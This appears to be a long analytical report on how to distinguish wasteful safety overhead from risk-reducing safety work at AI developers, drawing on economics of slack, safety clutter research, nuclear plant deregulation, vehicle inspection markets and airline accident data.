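# Distinguishing unproductive safety overhead from genuine safety work at AI developers

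## What does it mean to call safety work overhead?

Safety overhead is the staff, time and money that an AI developer devotes to managing the risks of its models, beyond what it devotes to building and selling them. In accounting, "overhead" covers costs such as rent and legal advice that a firm cannot tie to any one unit of output, and the term does not imply waste. In ordinary speech it often does. In arguments about safety staff, such as the 2026 dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team, people can switch from one sense to the other without anyone noticing.

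Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety staff do several different jobs. Some run evaluations, which test what a model can do, for instance whether it could help a person with modest training grow a dangerous pathogen or break into a company's network. Red-teamers look for wordings that get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Safeguards engineers build the filters and monitoring around models that the public can use. Security staff guard the model's weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Alignment researchers work on the longer-term problem of training models to pursue what their developers intend. Release reviewers read the test results before a launch and advise whether to go ahead.

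Several of these companies have also published a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A typical commitment would be that if tests show a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company will hold it back until it has stronger filters and tighter security in place. Following a framework takes a lot of work, because people have to design the tests, run them on each new model, judge whether the results cross a threshold and write it all up. An organisation chart doesn't show whether that work lowers the chance of harm.

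### Slack and X-inefficiency

Economists and management scholars have argued about spare resources in firms since at least the 1960s. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March treated the firm as a coalition of groups with different aims, each of which must get enough from the firm to stay. Their book, as quoted by Suzuki, defines organisational slack as the gap between the resources a firm has and "the payments required to maintain the coalition". These payments can include non-wage benefits, such as a comfortable deadline or an extra post. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* defines slack more plainly as whatever a firm allocates beyond the minimum needed for the tasks it has assigned.

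The plainer version is hard to apply because somebody has to know the minimum. The same paper links slack to asymmetric information, meaning that members of a firm know different things and want different things. The head of a safety team probably knows better than the finance director how many evaluators the next model will need, but she also has her own reasons to want a bigger team.

Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, described a related kind of waste that he called X-inefficiency, the shortfall between what a firm gets from its inputs and what it could get. Economists had concentrated on misallocation, where monopoly or tariffs send resources to the wrong places. Leibenstein collected estimates of that loss and found it tiny, often no more than a tenth of one per cent of national income. But those estimates assume that every firm already gets all it can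 out of its labour and machines, which he thought was false. At a steel plant in Horndal, Sweden, output per man-hour rose by 2 per cent a year without new investment. On a refrigerator assembly line in Israel, changes to work methods, machine use and pay cut unit costs by 43 per cent. Leibenstein admitted that nobody had shown such firms to be typical, and that extra inputs or luck played a part in some of the cases.

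Why would a firm leave that much on the table? His answer was that employment contracts leave effort largely open, that nobody fully knows what a given mix of inputs can yield, that some inputs (good management above all) have no proper market, and that firms unsure of themselves copy one another. He put the copying into a small model. Write c(t) for the industry's average unit cost in period t. Each firm looks at last period's average and sets its own costs in response, so that

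c(t) = A(c(t−1)),

where A is the weighted average of the firms' responses. Costs stop moving at the value c* for which A(c*) = c*, and nothing in the model makes c* the lowest cost the firms could reach. A whole industry can come to rest at a comfortable level because everyone is checking against everyone else. If AI developers size their safety teams by looking at each other's, the same could happen to them, except that their resting point could as easily be too low as too high.

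Economists expect competition to reduce both slack and X-inefficiency. A firm with high profits can pay its people more than it takes to keep them, and Leibenstein points to cases in Cyert and March's book where firms let unit costs rise when profits were high. When rivals push prices down, the firm loses that surplus and tends to lose the extra posts too. People in a firm sheltered from competition can also work less hard in return for less pressure and more pleasant relations with colleagues, but this becomes riskier when a firm that fails to cut its costs may go out of business. Some factories in India and Pakistan went back to their old methods after visiting productivity advisers left, which Leibenstein took as a sign that the managers knew the better methods but lacked the motivation to use them.

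Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, describes strong criticism from other economists, led by George Stigler, because Leibenstein was attacking the assumption that firms minimise costs. Leibenstein's own account leaves room for their objection. If workers value a calm workplace, then calm is one of the firm's outputs, and an outsider who calls it waste has counted only one of those outputs.

There is also a long-standing case for slack. Friedberg's *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management* describes Cyert and March's slack as hidden reserves that give people inside a firm some room to escape the constraints management puts on them. Bradley and colleagues' *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments* (2010) finds that some researchers think slack breeds inefficiency, while others think it buffers a firm against outside shocks and gives it room to experiment.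 The measurements are mixed, and researchers have partly reconciled them by fitting a curve instead of a straight line, so that the effect of more slack depends on how much the firm already has. On that reading, there is no general answer to whether slack helps, including for safety teams.

All of this economics depends on being able to count output, as Leibenstein's advisers could with refrigerators. A safety team's output is harm that did not happen, and nobody has a count of it.

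### Safety work and the safety of work

Researchers who study accidents in mining, construction and similar industries ran into this measurement problem before AI developers did. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) use "safety work" to mean activities whose primary purpose is to manage safety, such as risk assessments, audits, training and reports. They use "the safety of work" to mean an outcome, the prevention of injury. Because the outcome is extremely hard to measure, evidence of the activities comes to stand in for evidence of the outcome, and an organisation can document its safety work thoroughly while knowing very little about how safe it is.

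In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) described the link between safety work and workers' safety as a chain of steps. A site induction is supposed to change what a worker knows, which should change what the worker does, which should prevent an injury. The chain can break at any step, and reasonable people disagree about how plausible a given chain is. Evaluations of AI models depend on a similar chain, because a worrying score can only protect people if someone reads it, believes it and has the authority to change the launch.

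Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds. The table pairs each with an example from an AI developer.

| Kind of safety work | Purpose | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Social | To affirm that people in the organisation value safety | A staff meeting opens with ten minutes on a recent near miss |
| Demonstrated | To prove safety to outsiders | A team writes the system card, a public report on a model's tests that comes out with the model |
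| Administrative | To set rules and follow them | A programme manager checks that every evaluation has a signature before the release meeting |
| Physical | To change the working environment itself | An engineer installs a filter that blocks requests for help with nerve agents |

For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent of "physical" safety work is a change to the model, to the software around it or to who can access it. A single task can belong to more than one kind of safety work. Provan and Rae mention the "Take 5", a short hazard check before a job. A worker may do it because it helps, and write it down so that somebody can see later that it happened.

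The blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* accepts that many safety activities do nothing for the safety of work, but objects that the scheme's four categories leave out ethics and the people at risk, and that safety is really about helping people tackle risk. That may be a fair criticism of the scheme as a philosophy of safety, but it is a weaker objection to using the scheme to classify what people do at work.

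Studies of working safety professionals suggest that the first three kinds crowd out the fourth. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrate on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and often cannot say what a given task is meant to achieve. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) reports no compelling empirical evidence that safety professionals improve their organisations' safety outcomes. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because a lack of proof is to be expected when outcomes are so hard to measure. Rae told the inspectors that safety work sometimes makes a big difference, but that it is hard to say when. The findings also come from workplaces where the danger is mostly to the workers themselves, whereas an AI model can harm people with no connection to the company.

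Safety work that prevents no injuries may still have a use. Rae and Provan argue that an organisation that did none of it could not convince its stakeholders that it was doing enough, and so could not keep operating. For example, a company might have to submit a report to a regulator in order to operate, even if the report reduces no risk.

### Three kinds of safety spending

An auditor can classify a piece of safety work by asking what would happen if it stopped tomorrow. If the risk of harm would rise in an ordinary week, the work reduces risk now. If ordinary weeks would be no more dangerous but the company would cope worse with a surge of work or a failure, the work is reserve capacity. If stopping it would have neither effect, the work is unproductive safety overhead. The term refers only to harm, so work can be overhead even if a law or a customer requires it. This category includes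 much of what safety researchers call safety clutter, and Provan (2020) warns in *Safety clutter and what to do about it* that clutter can even increase risk.

How busy people are is a poor guide to whether their safety work is overhead. A team can work late every night on documents that don't affect any decision, while someone with little to do may be needed when two emergencies happen at once. The value of reserve capacity is roughly the chance of an emergency multiplied by the harm the extra capacity would prevent. A post needed once in five years will look idle for most of that time and may still be worth funding.

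Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can help with biological weapons, and one specialist reads the results and signs them. The company then pays a second specialist to read the same results.

In one version of the story, the second reviewer checks the raw transcripts and finds that the score was low because the testing software cut the model's answers off halfway. The team reruns the test and gets a higher score, so the company adds safeguards before launch, and the second reviewer's position reduces risk now.

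In another version, the first reviewer is excellent and the second finds nothing for years. Then two models come up for release in the same week, while the first reviewer is on leave. The second can take over immediately only because she has been reading results throughout and knows what normal ones look like. Her post is reserve capacity, and a manager who cut it in a quiet year would have seen no harm until that week.

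If a second reviewer gets the same summary page as the first, after executives have fixed the launch date, and has no power to delay anything, his post is unproductive overhead. He signs within minutes and misses whatever the first reviewer missed. His post may even do slight harm if the first reviewer reads less carefully because somebody else will check.

The job title, salary and signature in the log could be identical in all three versions. A long record without objections fits the second and third versions equally well. It also fits a fourth, in which the first reviewer takes more care because a colleague will read the same transcripts, so the second post reduces risk without ever catching an error. The post can change from one version to another while its formal description stays the same, for example when the reviewer loses access to the transcripts or when releases become more frequent.

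### Rival views of safety functions

People who argue about safety staff at AI developers tend to start from one of four views, some of which can be true together.

Leibenstein's reasoning gives some support to the view that safety functions are bloated. Slack should build up where money is plentiful and output is hard to measure, and a safety team at a well-funded developer fits both conditions. But by the same reasoning, a company under heavy pressure from rivals should have little slack. The reasoning also isn't specific to safety staff, since a product team with vague goals could have just as much slack.

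Others say that the work is largely for show, drawing on Rae and Provan's description of safety work as primarily a performance. Rae and Provan do not conclude that organisations should stop the performance. Work done to demonstrate safety can also improve it indirectly, as when a developer publishes its test methods and an outside researcher spots a flaw.

The argument that safety functions are far too small is that a developer pays the whole cost of its safety staff, while a serious accident would mostly harm people outside the company. A developer that weighs only its own costs and benefits will therefore spend too little on safety. Economists make the same argument about pollution, and it would hold even if every safety employee were superb. But more hiring would not necessarily help. Ajslev, Møller and Nimb, in *Occupational Safety and Health Coordinators*, summarise Rae and Provan's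 research as finding too much effort on social, demonstrated and administrative safety work and too little on physical safety work. If AI developers resemble those workplaces, a safety function could be overstaffed for some kinds of work and understaffed for others, and new recruits might join the overstaffed kinds.

Finally, some argue that safety people work better in product teams than in a separate department. The ethnography by Provan and colleagues gives this some support. It found that physical safety work was organisationally difficult for safety professionals, whereas an engineer on the product team can change the product directly. But it also found that line managers' objectives took priority over safety professionals' advice. This is a reason against putting reviewers in product teams, because a reviewer who thinks a launch should be delayed would have to say so to the manager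 who runs the launch and supervises them.

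## How does safety work that reduces no risk arise and persist?

In 2018 Rae, Provan and two co-authors introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make operations safer. Rae said in an interview for Safety Labs by Slice's *How to reduce safety clutter* that his research group had been putting observers into workplaces for weeks or months at a time for other projects. The co-authors pooled what they had seen, then took their tentative conclusions to safety practitioners to find out which ones the practitioners would dispute. This method can explain how clutter forms, but it can't show how common it is.

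Rae also said the evidence is thinnest on whether clutter does harm. It clearly takes time from people whose attention matters. In extreme cases, supervisors leave the shop floor at midday and spend the afternoon on paperwork for the next day. But proving that this causes accidents would be hard, and an experiment might be unethical.

### Duplication, generalisation and over-specification

Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter* (2026), summarise the three mechanisms that Rae and his co-authors proposed for how such work arises. The first is duplication, or doing several similar activities that serve the same function. In one of Rae's projects, a subcontractor's worker had to attend five inductions before starting work: a general one and a project-specific one from the client, the same pair from the contractor, and another for the site. Everyone had a sensible reason. The client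 and the contractor each had to show that every worker had done an induction, and project managers added their own because the general ones were too vague.

Suppose an AI developer's evaluation team runs 200 biology questions on a new model for the release meeting. The policy team then runs the same 200 questions through the same software for its own report. The two scores agree, but they would also agree if the software were cutting the model's answers short, so the agreement doesn't rule out that error.

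Rae argues on The Safety of Work, the podcast he hosts with Provan, that when two activities perform the same function, at least one must be unnecessary. This is true of checks only if the second cannot catch the first one's mistakes. If the policy team wrote its own questions and used different software, its work would look almost as repetitive in a budget but be much more useful.

Generalisation happens when a company applies a rule where the risk behind it is absent. Rae has heard of a manager who had to tick off ten company-wide safety rules on a site where nobody was working at height. He asked someone to put up a ladder so he could confirm they were following the rule on heights. Provan describes companies that required permits for their most dangerous jobs and then extended them to every job. Workers had to fill in five or ten times as many permits, learned to do it quickly and stopped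 treating the dangerous jobs differently.

An AI developer might write a questionnaire on biological misuse with its largest models in mind. If a later policy requires the questionnaire for every release, including a small model that only turns speech into text, the engineers on that model will waste an afternoon answering "not applicable" forty times. The greater danger is that reviewers get so used to empty questionnaires that they skim the one for a large model.

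Over-specification means specifying a safety measure in so much detail that it becomes a burden. Whenever something goes wrong, somebody adds a step, which then also applies to jobs nobody had in mind. Rae's example is a vehicle checklist that includes whether the fuel cap is on, so the driver of an electric car must either lie on the form or do something pointless. Provan and Rae told the Australian inspectors about a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop.

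A hypothetical release checklist at an AI developer starts with 12 items and gains one after every incident until it has 60. One item requires the reviewer to confirm that the list of blocked websites is up to date, although the model cannot browse the web. The reviewer learns that some items are meaningless and starts ticking all of them quickly, including the one for confirming that someone has read the raw test transcripts.

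### Why adding is easier than removing

Clutter builds up because companies create it faster than they clear it out. Rae first became interested in the subject when a company's general manager for safety complained to him about the Take 5 hazard check. The manager could have introduced the check overnight with no evidence that it worked, but removing it required the board's approval and evidence that it did not work.

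Organizations also have far more occasions to add safety work than to remove it. Accident investigations produce recommendations, and audits produce corrective actions. A report that passes through several layers of management tends to collect a new idea at each one, because approving it without comment feels lazy. Rae could think of only one accident inquiry that counted an accumulation of rules among the causes, the one into the rail crash at Clapham Junction in London.

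It might be reasonable to demand more evidence before removing a check. If dropping a useful check could kill someone and keeping a useless one only takes time, a cautious manager should lean towards keeping both. Rae replies that time matters for safety too, because a crew that spends half an hour on a second, identical induction will rush a little more and take a few shortcuts later in the day. This is a good answer where the freed time goes into doing the work more carefully, but it would be a poor one at an AI developer that dropped a check and used the time to launch sooner.

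Fear probably keeps more clutter in place than any calculation of this kind. Provan says that when he asks people what stops them from removing something they know to be ineffective, two-thirds say they fear legal liability, and the other third worry that it might be protecting someone after all. He doesn't say how many people he asked or how he chose them, but it is striking that most of them name a danger to themselves or their employer.

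Rae suspects that "legal reasons" is a respectable way of saying that people are afraid of criticism, or of having done the wrong thing. He points out that a company can spend more on paperwork than it would ever pay in fines, and that evidence of token effort looks terrible in a prosecution, though neither he nor Provan is a lawyer. Many companies have also told him that a regulator required some document when the regulator told him directly that it did not want it. An auditor can check such a claim by asking the regulator.

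The way companies organise safety work may add to the problem. Rae argues that a separate safety department does not buy equipment, choose staff or design how people do their jobs, so it tries to influence these decisions through forms and procedures. He calls this explanation tentative. Inquiries into the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia called for independent safety departments, but on Rae's argument, the more independent a department becomes, the more it has to rely on paperwork. This would also complicate the case for independent reviewers at AI developers.

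### Where the pressure comes from in construction

Most accounts of safety clutter come from safety researchers or frontline workers. Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) looked for a wider range of views in *Decluttering Safety*, an RMIT University study. They interviewed 18 people in Australian construction: nine from contractors, three from trade unions, two from clients, two from regulators, one from an employers' association and one from a consultancy. From the interviews, they identified nine attributes of clutter and sorted them into three groups, each with a different remedy.

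| Group | Attributes | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misintended | Adds no value; is a tick-box exercise; serves to demonstrate compliance | Remove it or keep it to a minimum |
| Excessive | Has long or complex documents; repeats other work; goes beyond what is needed in order to satisfy third parties | Cut it back to the essentials |
| Irrelevant | Is out of date; leaves out the workers; has little to do with how people really do the job | Redesign it with the workers |

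The study also lists ten causes. Three come from outside the company: overlapping regulations and certification schemes, clients with inconsistent demands (including frequent audits), and workers who move constantly between contractors. Two are defensive reactions to that pressure, in which companies write documents to protect themselves from liability and use them to shift blame onto workers. The other five arise inside the company. People misunderstand what a rule was for, add requirements without ever reviewing the old ones, write procedures to justify their own department, fill in forms under time pressure, and fail to consult the workers properly.

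These causes can reinforce one another. An employers' representative said that safe work method statements, which set out how to do a dangerous job, had grown to between 60 and 90 pages. Because nobody read them, companies introduced a short hazard card that covered the same material, but they kept the statements too.

The ten causes would not all apply equally well to AI developers. Few developers have anything like the building industry's chains of subcontractors, but any company can add requirements without reviewing the old ones. The claim about departments justifying themselves is the most relevant to disputes over safety headcount, but it calls for some caution because it came from a union representative talking about employers' safety and personnel departments, who may have had reasons to think badly of them.

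Raheemy and colleagues studied a larger group in North American construction. They held three focus groups of about seven hours each with 29 experienced safety practitioners, and one researcher shadowed crews on 11 sites for around 200 hours. They concluded that clutter is a feature of how people carry out an activity, and that it is usually a mistake to call a whole activity clutter. For example, one work permit in their data may well be useful, but it needs signatures from four departments when only one has relevant oversight, so the other three signatures are waste.

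Conditional clutter is waste that a better design would remove. Pure clutter is work that no redesign could make useful, such as training for a task that the job no longer includes. The distinction matters for staffing. If an AI developer found that its evaluation reports were going unread, it would have reason to change who receives them, or when, before dismissing the people who run the evaluations.

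### Symbolic compliance

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then keep those structures separate from everyday work. The result is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation keeps the outward form of a rule without changing its practice. In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which people follow the procedure but following it does little or nothing for its goal.

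When managers concentrate on whether work meets the requirements, people work one way in front of a supervisor or inspector and another way when nobody is watching. Provan and Rae call this simulated compliance. Field crews at one company told Provan that they reported only what they could not hide. The company could have had an excellent reporting procedure and tidy records while learning very little about its own accidents.

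The gap between means and ends is harder to see because nobody is cheating. Provan describes a company whose drivers had to fill in a form with their route and planned breaks, which a manager then signed. Later the company installed tracking equipment that showed a control room where every vehicle was, around the clock. The drivers went on filling in the form, perhaps quite accurately, although the control room already had better information. (One of the contractors in the RMIT interviews told a nearly identical story five years later, so it may not be a second case.)

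Suppose an AI developer's safety framework requires a test of hacking skill before each release. Staff run the test on time, record the score honestly and send it to the right committee. But the questions are so old that every recent model answers all of them, so the score no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had followed its framework would find nothing wrong. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that give assurance without good grounds.

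### Contribution, confidence and consensus

Rae and Provan suggest finding clutter by asking three questions about every safety activity. The first, contribution, is which risk the activity is meant to reduce, and how. The second, confidence, is what information shows that it is reducing that risk. The third, consensus, is whether everyone with a stake in the activity agrees that it is needed, including managers, technical specialists and the workers it is supposed to protect.

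Even specialists can struggle to say what a task contributes to safety. An ethnography by Provan and colleagues found that safety professionals often could not state a task's objective and made little use of safety research to guide their work. The study drew on monthly interviews with 12 middle-ranking and senior practitioners over six months, and on more than 240 hours of fieldwork by an embedded researcher.

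The published summary uses the word "often" without giving a count, and twelve people are too few to represent a profession. A task can also be useful even if the person doing it explains it badly. But a company cannot find out whether a task works if nobody there can say what it is for.

People often assume they already have evidence that a safety process works. Provan visited a mine whose managers told him that their Take 5 process worked well because workers filled in hundreds of cards a day. He and the managers went through all the cards from one month, about 8,000. Only two identified a hazard, and the same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job had to be done, so he did it and ticked the boxes as usual.

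Provan asked a safety team of about 150 people to rate about 25 of their company's safety activities, from one to five, by how much each reduced risk. More than half of the activities got a neutral rating, which Provan found upsetting. This is a bad sign about how much the team knew, but a neutral rating may mean "I don't know", and activities that nobody can assess may still be useful.

### Why opinion is weak evidence

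Managers at a mine in Papua New Guinea wanted Provan to help them remove clutter, and he suggested starting with the cards that workers completed before each job. The managers agreed that the cards were useless, because head office required them in English, which the workers did not speak. Provan then found that supervisors filled them in by sitting down with groups of ten or twelve workers, asking each of them about the job and writing down the answers. He called it the best pre-job conversation he had seen in 20 years.

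The managers, the safety staff and the visiting expert had all been ready to condemn a process that seems to have been working. Provan's second verdict is also an opinion, because he credits the cards with the mine's years without injuries but had no similar mine without cards to compare it with.

People's answers also depend on who is asking. Workers have good reasons to tell a safety manager that they value a procedure, since they might lose their jobs if they disagree. Rae thinks safety professionals are strongly inclined to believe that their existing practices work. Frontline staff feel the burden of a check every day but may never see the rare accident it prevents. An engineer at an AI developer who has completed the same pre-release review 30 times without incident knows more about how tedious it is than about what it would catch.

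Both construction studies have this weakness because they recorded what interviewees considered clutter but did not test whether removing it made sites safer or more dangerous. Raheemy and colleagues say they did not measure safety outcomes. Lim and colleagues warn that the consequences of removing supposed clutter remain untested, and that companies could remove something that protects people.

"Untested" is a little too strong, because the warning cites a work from 1997, two decades before the term safety clutter appeared, and there have been some trials since. Provan says that in controlled experiments, removing burdensome safety work led workers to take more safety precautions on their own initiative and comply better with the remaining requirements, but he presented no figures. According to Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety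 decluttering*, a project at an Australian water utility found that safety documents had little to do with keeping crews safe and that removing clutter raised productivity. CSRA's *Decluttering Safety*, a project description from the research alliance behind the North American study, describes planned field experiments on removal. These are useful beginnings, but better behaviour and higher productivity don't show that there were fewer serious accidents, which are too rare to measure in a short trial.

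Better evidence may not be enough to get rid of clutter. Rae used to believe that a controlled trial would give managers the cover they needed to stop a useless activity. He now says that the companies that helped his group run such trials still use certain activities despite seeing what he regards as conclusive evidence that they did not work. His advice has shifted towards making new safety work harder to introduce. For example, an accident investigation would describe a problem and leave the company to compare and try out solutions before adopting one.

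## Does competition remove waste, or does it remove safety?

A firm that is losing customers to rivals has less money for procedures its managers know to be useless, such as forms that nobody reads, and less for checks that protect people outside the firm. The pressure might force managers to drop the useless procedures, but they have no particular reason to cut those first.

### Four programmes under pressure

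Suppose a firm has to drop everything that doesn't pay for itself. Write c for the yearly cost of a safety programme and b for its yearly benefit to the firm, such as the accidents it would have paid for or the customers it keeps. Write e for the benefit to everyone else. The firm keeps the programme only if

b > c,

while people as a whole are better off with it if b + e > c. The benefit to outsiders plays no part in the firm's decision, however large it is.

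Imagine an AI developer with four safety programmes, each costing $1 million a year. Programme A is a questionnaire whose answers nobody uses. B tests whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. C is an annual safety report that reassures customers but doesn't change the models. D looks for faults that would take the service offline and expose people's private data.

| Programme | Benefit to the firm | Benefit to outsiders | Under competition |
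|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $0 | Firm cuts it |
| B | $0.4 million | $5 million | Firm cuts it |
| C | $1.5 million | $0 | Firm keeps it |
| D | $2 million | $3 million | Firm keeps it |

The firm saves $2 million by cutting A and B and gives up $0.4 million in benefits, for a net gain of $1.6 million. Outsiders lose $5 million. The cuts therefore cause a combined net loss of $3.4 million, even though one of the two programmes was pure waste.

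An auditor who arrived afterwards would find C and D still running, but would be wrong to infer that the two missing programmes had been useless or that both remaining programmes reduce risk. B was the most valuable of the four, and C is unproductive safety overhead even though it makes money.

A firm sheltered from competition might keep all four, but it might also spend its surplus on A and C and never start B. A surplus makes it possible to do work that benefits outsiders, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to do it.

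The firm would keep B if it had to pay for more than 12 per cent of the harm to outsiders that B prevents. If s is the share it pays, keeping the programme is worthwhile when 0.4 + 5s > 1. In this example, a law that made developers pay for a fifth of the damage would be enough, and so would another $0.7 million of business from customers who cared about biological misuse.

This model treats b as a fixed number, but competition can change what safety is worth to a firm, as with nuclear power stations. It also assumes that a firm either keeps a programme or cuts it, but a firm can keep the programme in name while weakening the work, as with vehicle inspections.

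### Nuclear plants after deregulation

At the end of 1998, traditional electric utilities still owned every nuclear reactor in the United States. Regulators generally let a utility charge its customers enough to cover its costs and earn a return on its investment, largely regardless of how well its reactors ran. Then many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which had to cover their costs by selling power at market prices.

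In an early draft of *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2011) used 40 years of monthly records to compare the sold reactors with the others. The sales and accompanying mergers were associated with a 10 per cent rise in operating efficiency, mostly because reactors shut down less often and for shorter periods. This added more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year without any new plants. The earlier shortfall is an example of what Leibenstein called X-inefficiency.

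The new owners had a strong incentive to find the waste. Davis and Wolfram estimate that an extra hour of operation at a typical two-reactor plant is worth $120,000. Nearly all of that is profit, because nuclear fuel is cheap and staff are paid whether or not the reactors are running.

The worry was that companies this eager to keep reactors running would skimp on safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this using difference-in-differences. She took the change in unsafe events at the plants that changed hands and subtracted the change at the plants that didn't. This should remove the effect of anything that affected the whole industry, such as better equipment or a new federal rule.

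She found that safety improved at the sold plants. They had fewer fires and fewer of the unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. Regulators took serious enforcement action against them less often, and their workers received less radiation. Because such events are rare, the estimates are noisy.

Hausman suggests that the owners' profit motive explains the result. A safety incident can shut a plant for a long time, and a company selling power in a competitive market loses revenue while the plant is shut. A utility that could recover its costs from customers was much less affected. In the model's terms, competition raised b for any maintenance that prevented both accidents and outages, making that maintenance a programme like D.

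Five years later, Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, challenged the research on initiating events, the unplanned emergency shutdowns that serve as a main measure of reactor safety. After correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods, they found a much smaller and less significant effect. The effect was not statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in the same journal with a two-page *Comment*.

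An improvement that depends on two years of data is weak evidence that competition makes reactors safer. But Lei and Tsai did not report that safety got worse, and their criticism concerned emergency shutdowns, while Hausman also looked at fires, enforcement and radiation. Davis and Wolfram found fewer emergency shutdowns at the sold reactors too. Their estimate fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.09), but it was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than 5 per cent. Competition seems to have removed a lot of waste from these plants without a measurable loss of safety, though whether it made them safer remains uncertain.

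The risk people fear most from a reactor, a catastrophe, can't be measured this way. Hausman had to assume that plants with fewer small incidents are also less likely to have a catastrophe. That is plausible when one fault, such as a worn valve, can cause both. But an owner could maintain everything that prevents outages and neglect something comparable to programme B, such as a backup pump that would matter only in a disaster.

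Reactor owners also don't bear the full cost of a disaster. According to a Cato Institute article, when the federal insurance scheme covered 103 reactors, it capped the industry's liability for one accident at about $9.5 billion, while credible estimates of the damage from a serious accident ran into the hundreds of billions. The industry would pay less than 5 per cent of the damage from a $200 billion accident.

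Hausman therefore doesn't treat her result as a case for leaving safety to the market. Her explanation depends on a strict regulator; carelessness is expensive in large part because the regulator can close a plant it considers unsafe. She also warns that the result may not hold for a plant about to close for good, since its owner has few future profits to protect.

### Vehicle inspections with and without rivals

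Many governments license private garages to check that cars are safe and don't pollute too much. The driver chooses the garage and usually wants a pass. The people who breathe the exhaust are not the garage's customers, so competition gives garages a reason to please drivers even when that harms other people.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28,001,355 emissions tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages had to compete in other ways. Drivers who failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and when they left, the garage also lost their repair business.

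Each additional facility within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, and the effect remained after the researchers allowed for a car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since 93 per cent of cars passed, an increase of 0.07 points means that about one in 100 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead.

Bennett and colleagues identified 442 facilities that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. These facilities did not become more lenient when there were more other facilities nearby, which is good evidence against the explanation that garages in busy areas are better at repairs.

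Their other answer relies on a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can cheat by wiping the fault codes from a car's computer just before the test. The computer then needs some driving to finish its self-checks, so a car with too many unfinished checks fails. Cars from the 2000 model year or earlier could pass with two unfinished checks, but newer cars could have only one, which made cheating harder. The effect of nearby rivals was concentrated among the older cars and almost absent among the newer ones, a pattern that better repairs wouldn't produce.

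The effect in Chile was much larger. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) has the advantage of studying a country where the government decides how many inspection firms may operate in each area. About half of the 50-odd local markets had only one firm. Between 2013 and 2024, the government invited an additional firm into 13 markets. The paper uses more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare results for the same car and the same firm before and after a rival arrived.

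When a rival entered, a car's chance of passing the whole inspection at the existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the pollution test rose by about 5 points from a base of 90 per cent, so inspectors failed about half as many dirty cars as before. Pass rates began to climb at least six months before the rival opened. Firms typically knew about a new rival a year in advance, and may have wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice.

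The two sets of results are compatible if the first rival causes most of the damage. New York garages already had many competitors, so one more made little difference. Barahona and colleagues checked this by applying the New York method to Santiago, a city with several inspection firms, and found almost no effect there either. For the same reason, an auditor who compared an AI developer that has five strong rivals with one that has six could wrongly conclude that competition doesn't matter.

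Two firms that share a fixed pool of drivers would both be better off honest, because if both cheat, neither gains customers and both risk losing their licences. But in the researchers' model, each firm does best by matching the other. An honest firm loses drivers to a lenient one, so once one firm is lenient, the other has good reason to follow. The market could in principle settle on honesty, but the Chilean market did not.

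Air-quality stations in markets with a new competitor also recorded about 20 per cent more fine-particle pollution. Traffic growth may explain some or all of the increase, because the government mostly added firms where the number of vehicles was growing. Another reason for caution is that a California study cited in the paper found no measurable effect on air quality from repairs after a failed test. Traffic accidents in Chile showed no sign of increasing, perhaps because drivers noticed bad brakes themselves.

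Drivers still brought in their cars and inspectors still issued certificates throughout, so counting inspections would not have revealed a problem. The warning signs were in the pass rates and the inspection times. Inspection times fell by an average of 26 per cent, although faster service could account for some of that.

The weakened inspections were still worth having. The researchers roughly estimate that, compared with having a single firm do all the inspections, vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31.3 per cent higher under the current system and would be 55.5 per cent higher with no inspections. The programme had therefore lost more than half of its effect on emissions, but abolishing it because inspectors passed cars that should have failed would have made the air worse.

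### Debt, profit targets and booms

Competition can also affect safety indirectly, by leaving a firm short of money. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for this among 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She fitted an equation in which an airline's expected number of accidents in a year is

D × exp(k − 0.97m),

where D is its number of flights, m is its operating profit in the previous year as a share of revenue, and k stands for everything else, such as the length of its flights and whether it flew in Alaska. If profit rises by 7.6 percentage points, the exponent falls by about 0.074, so the airline should have roughly 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. For an airline with 3.42 accidents per million flights, that means a drop to 3.17.

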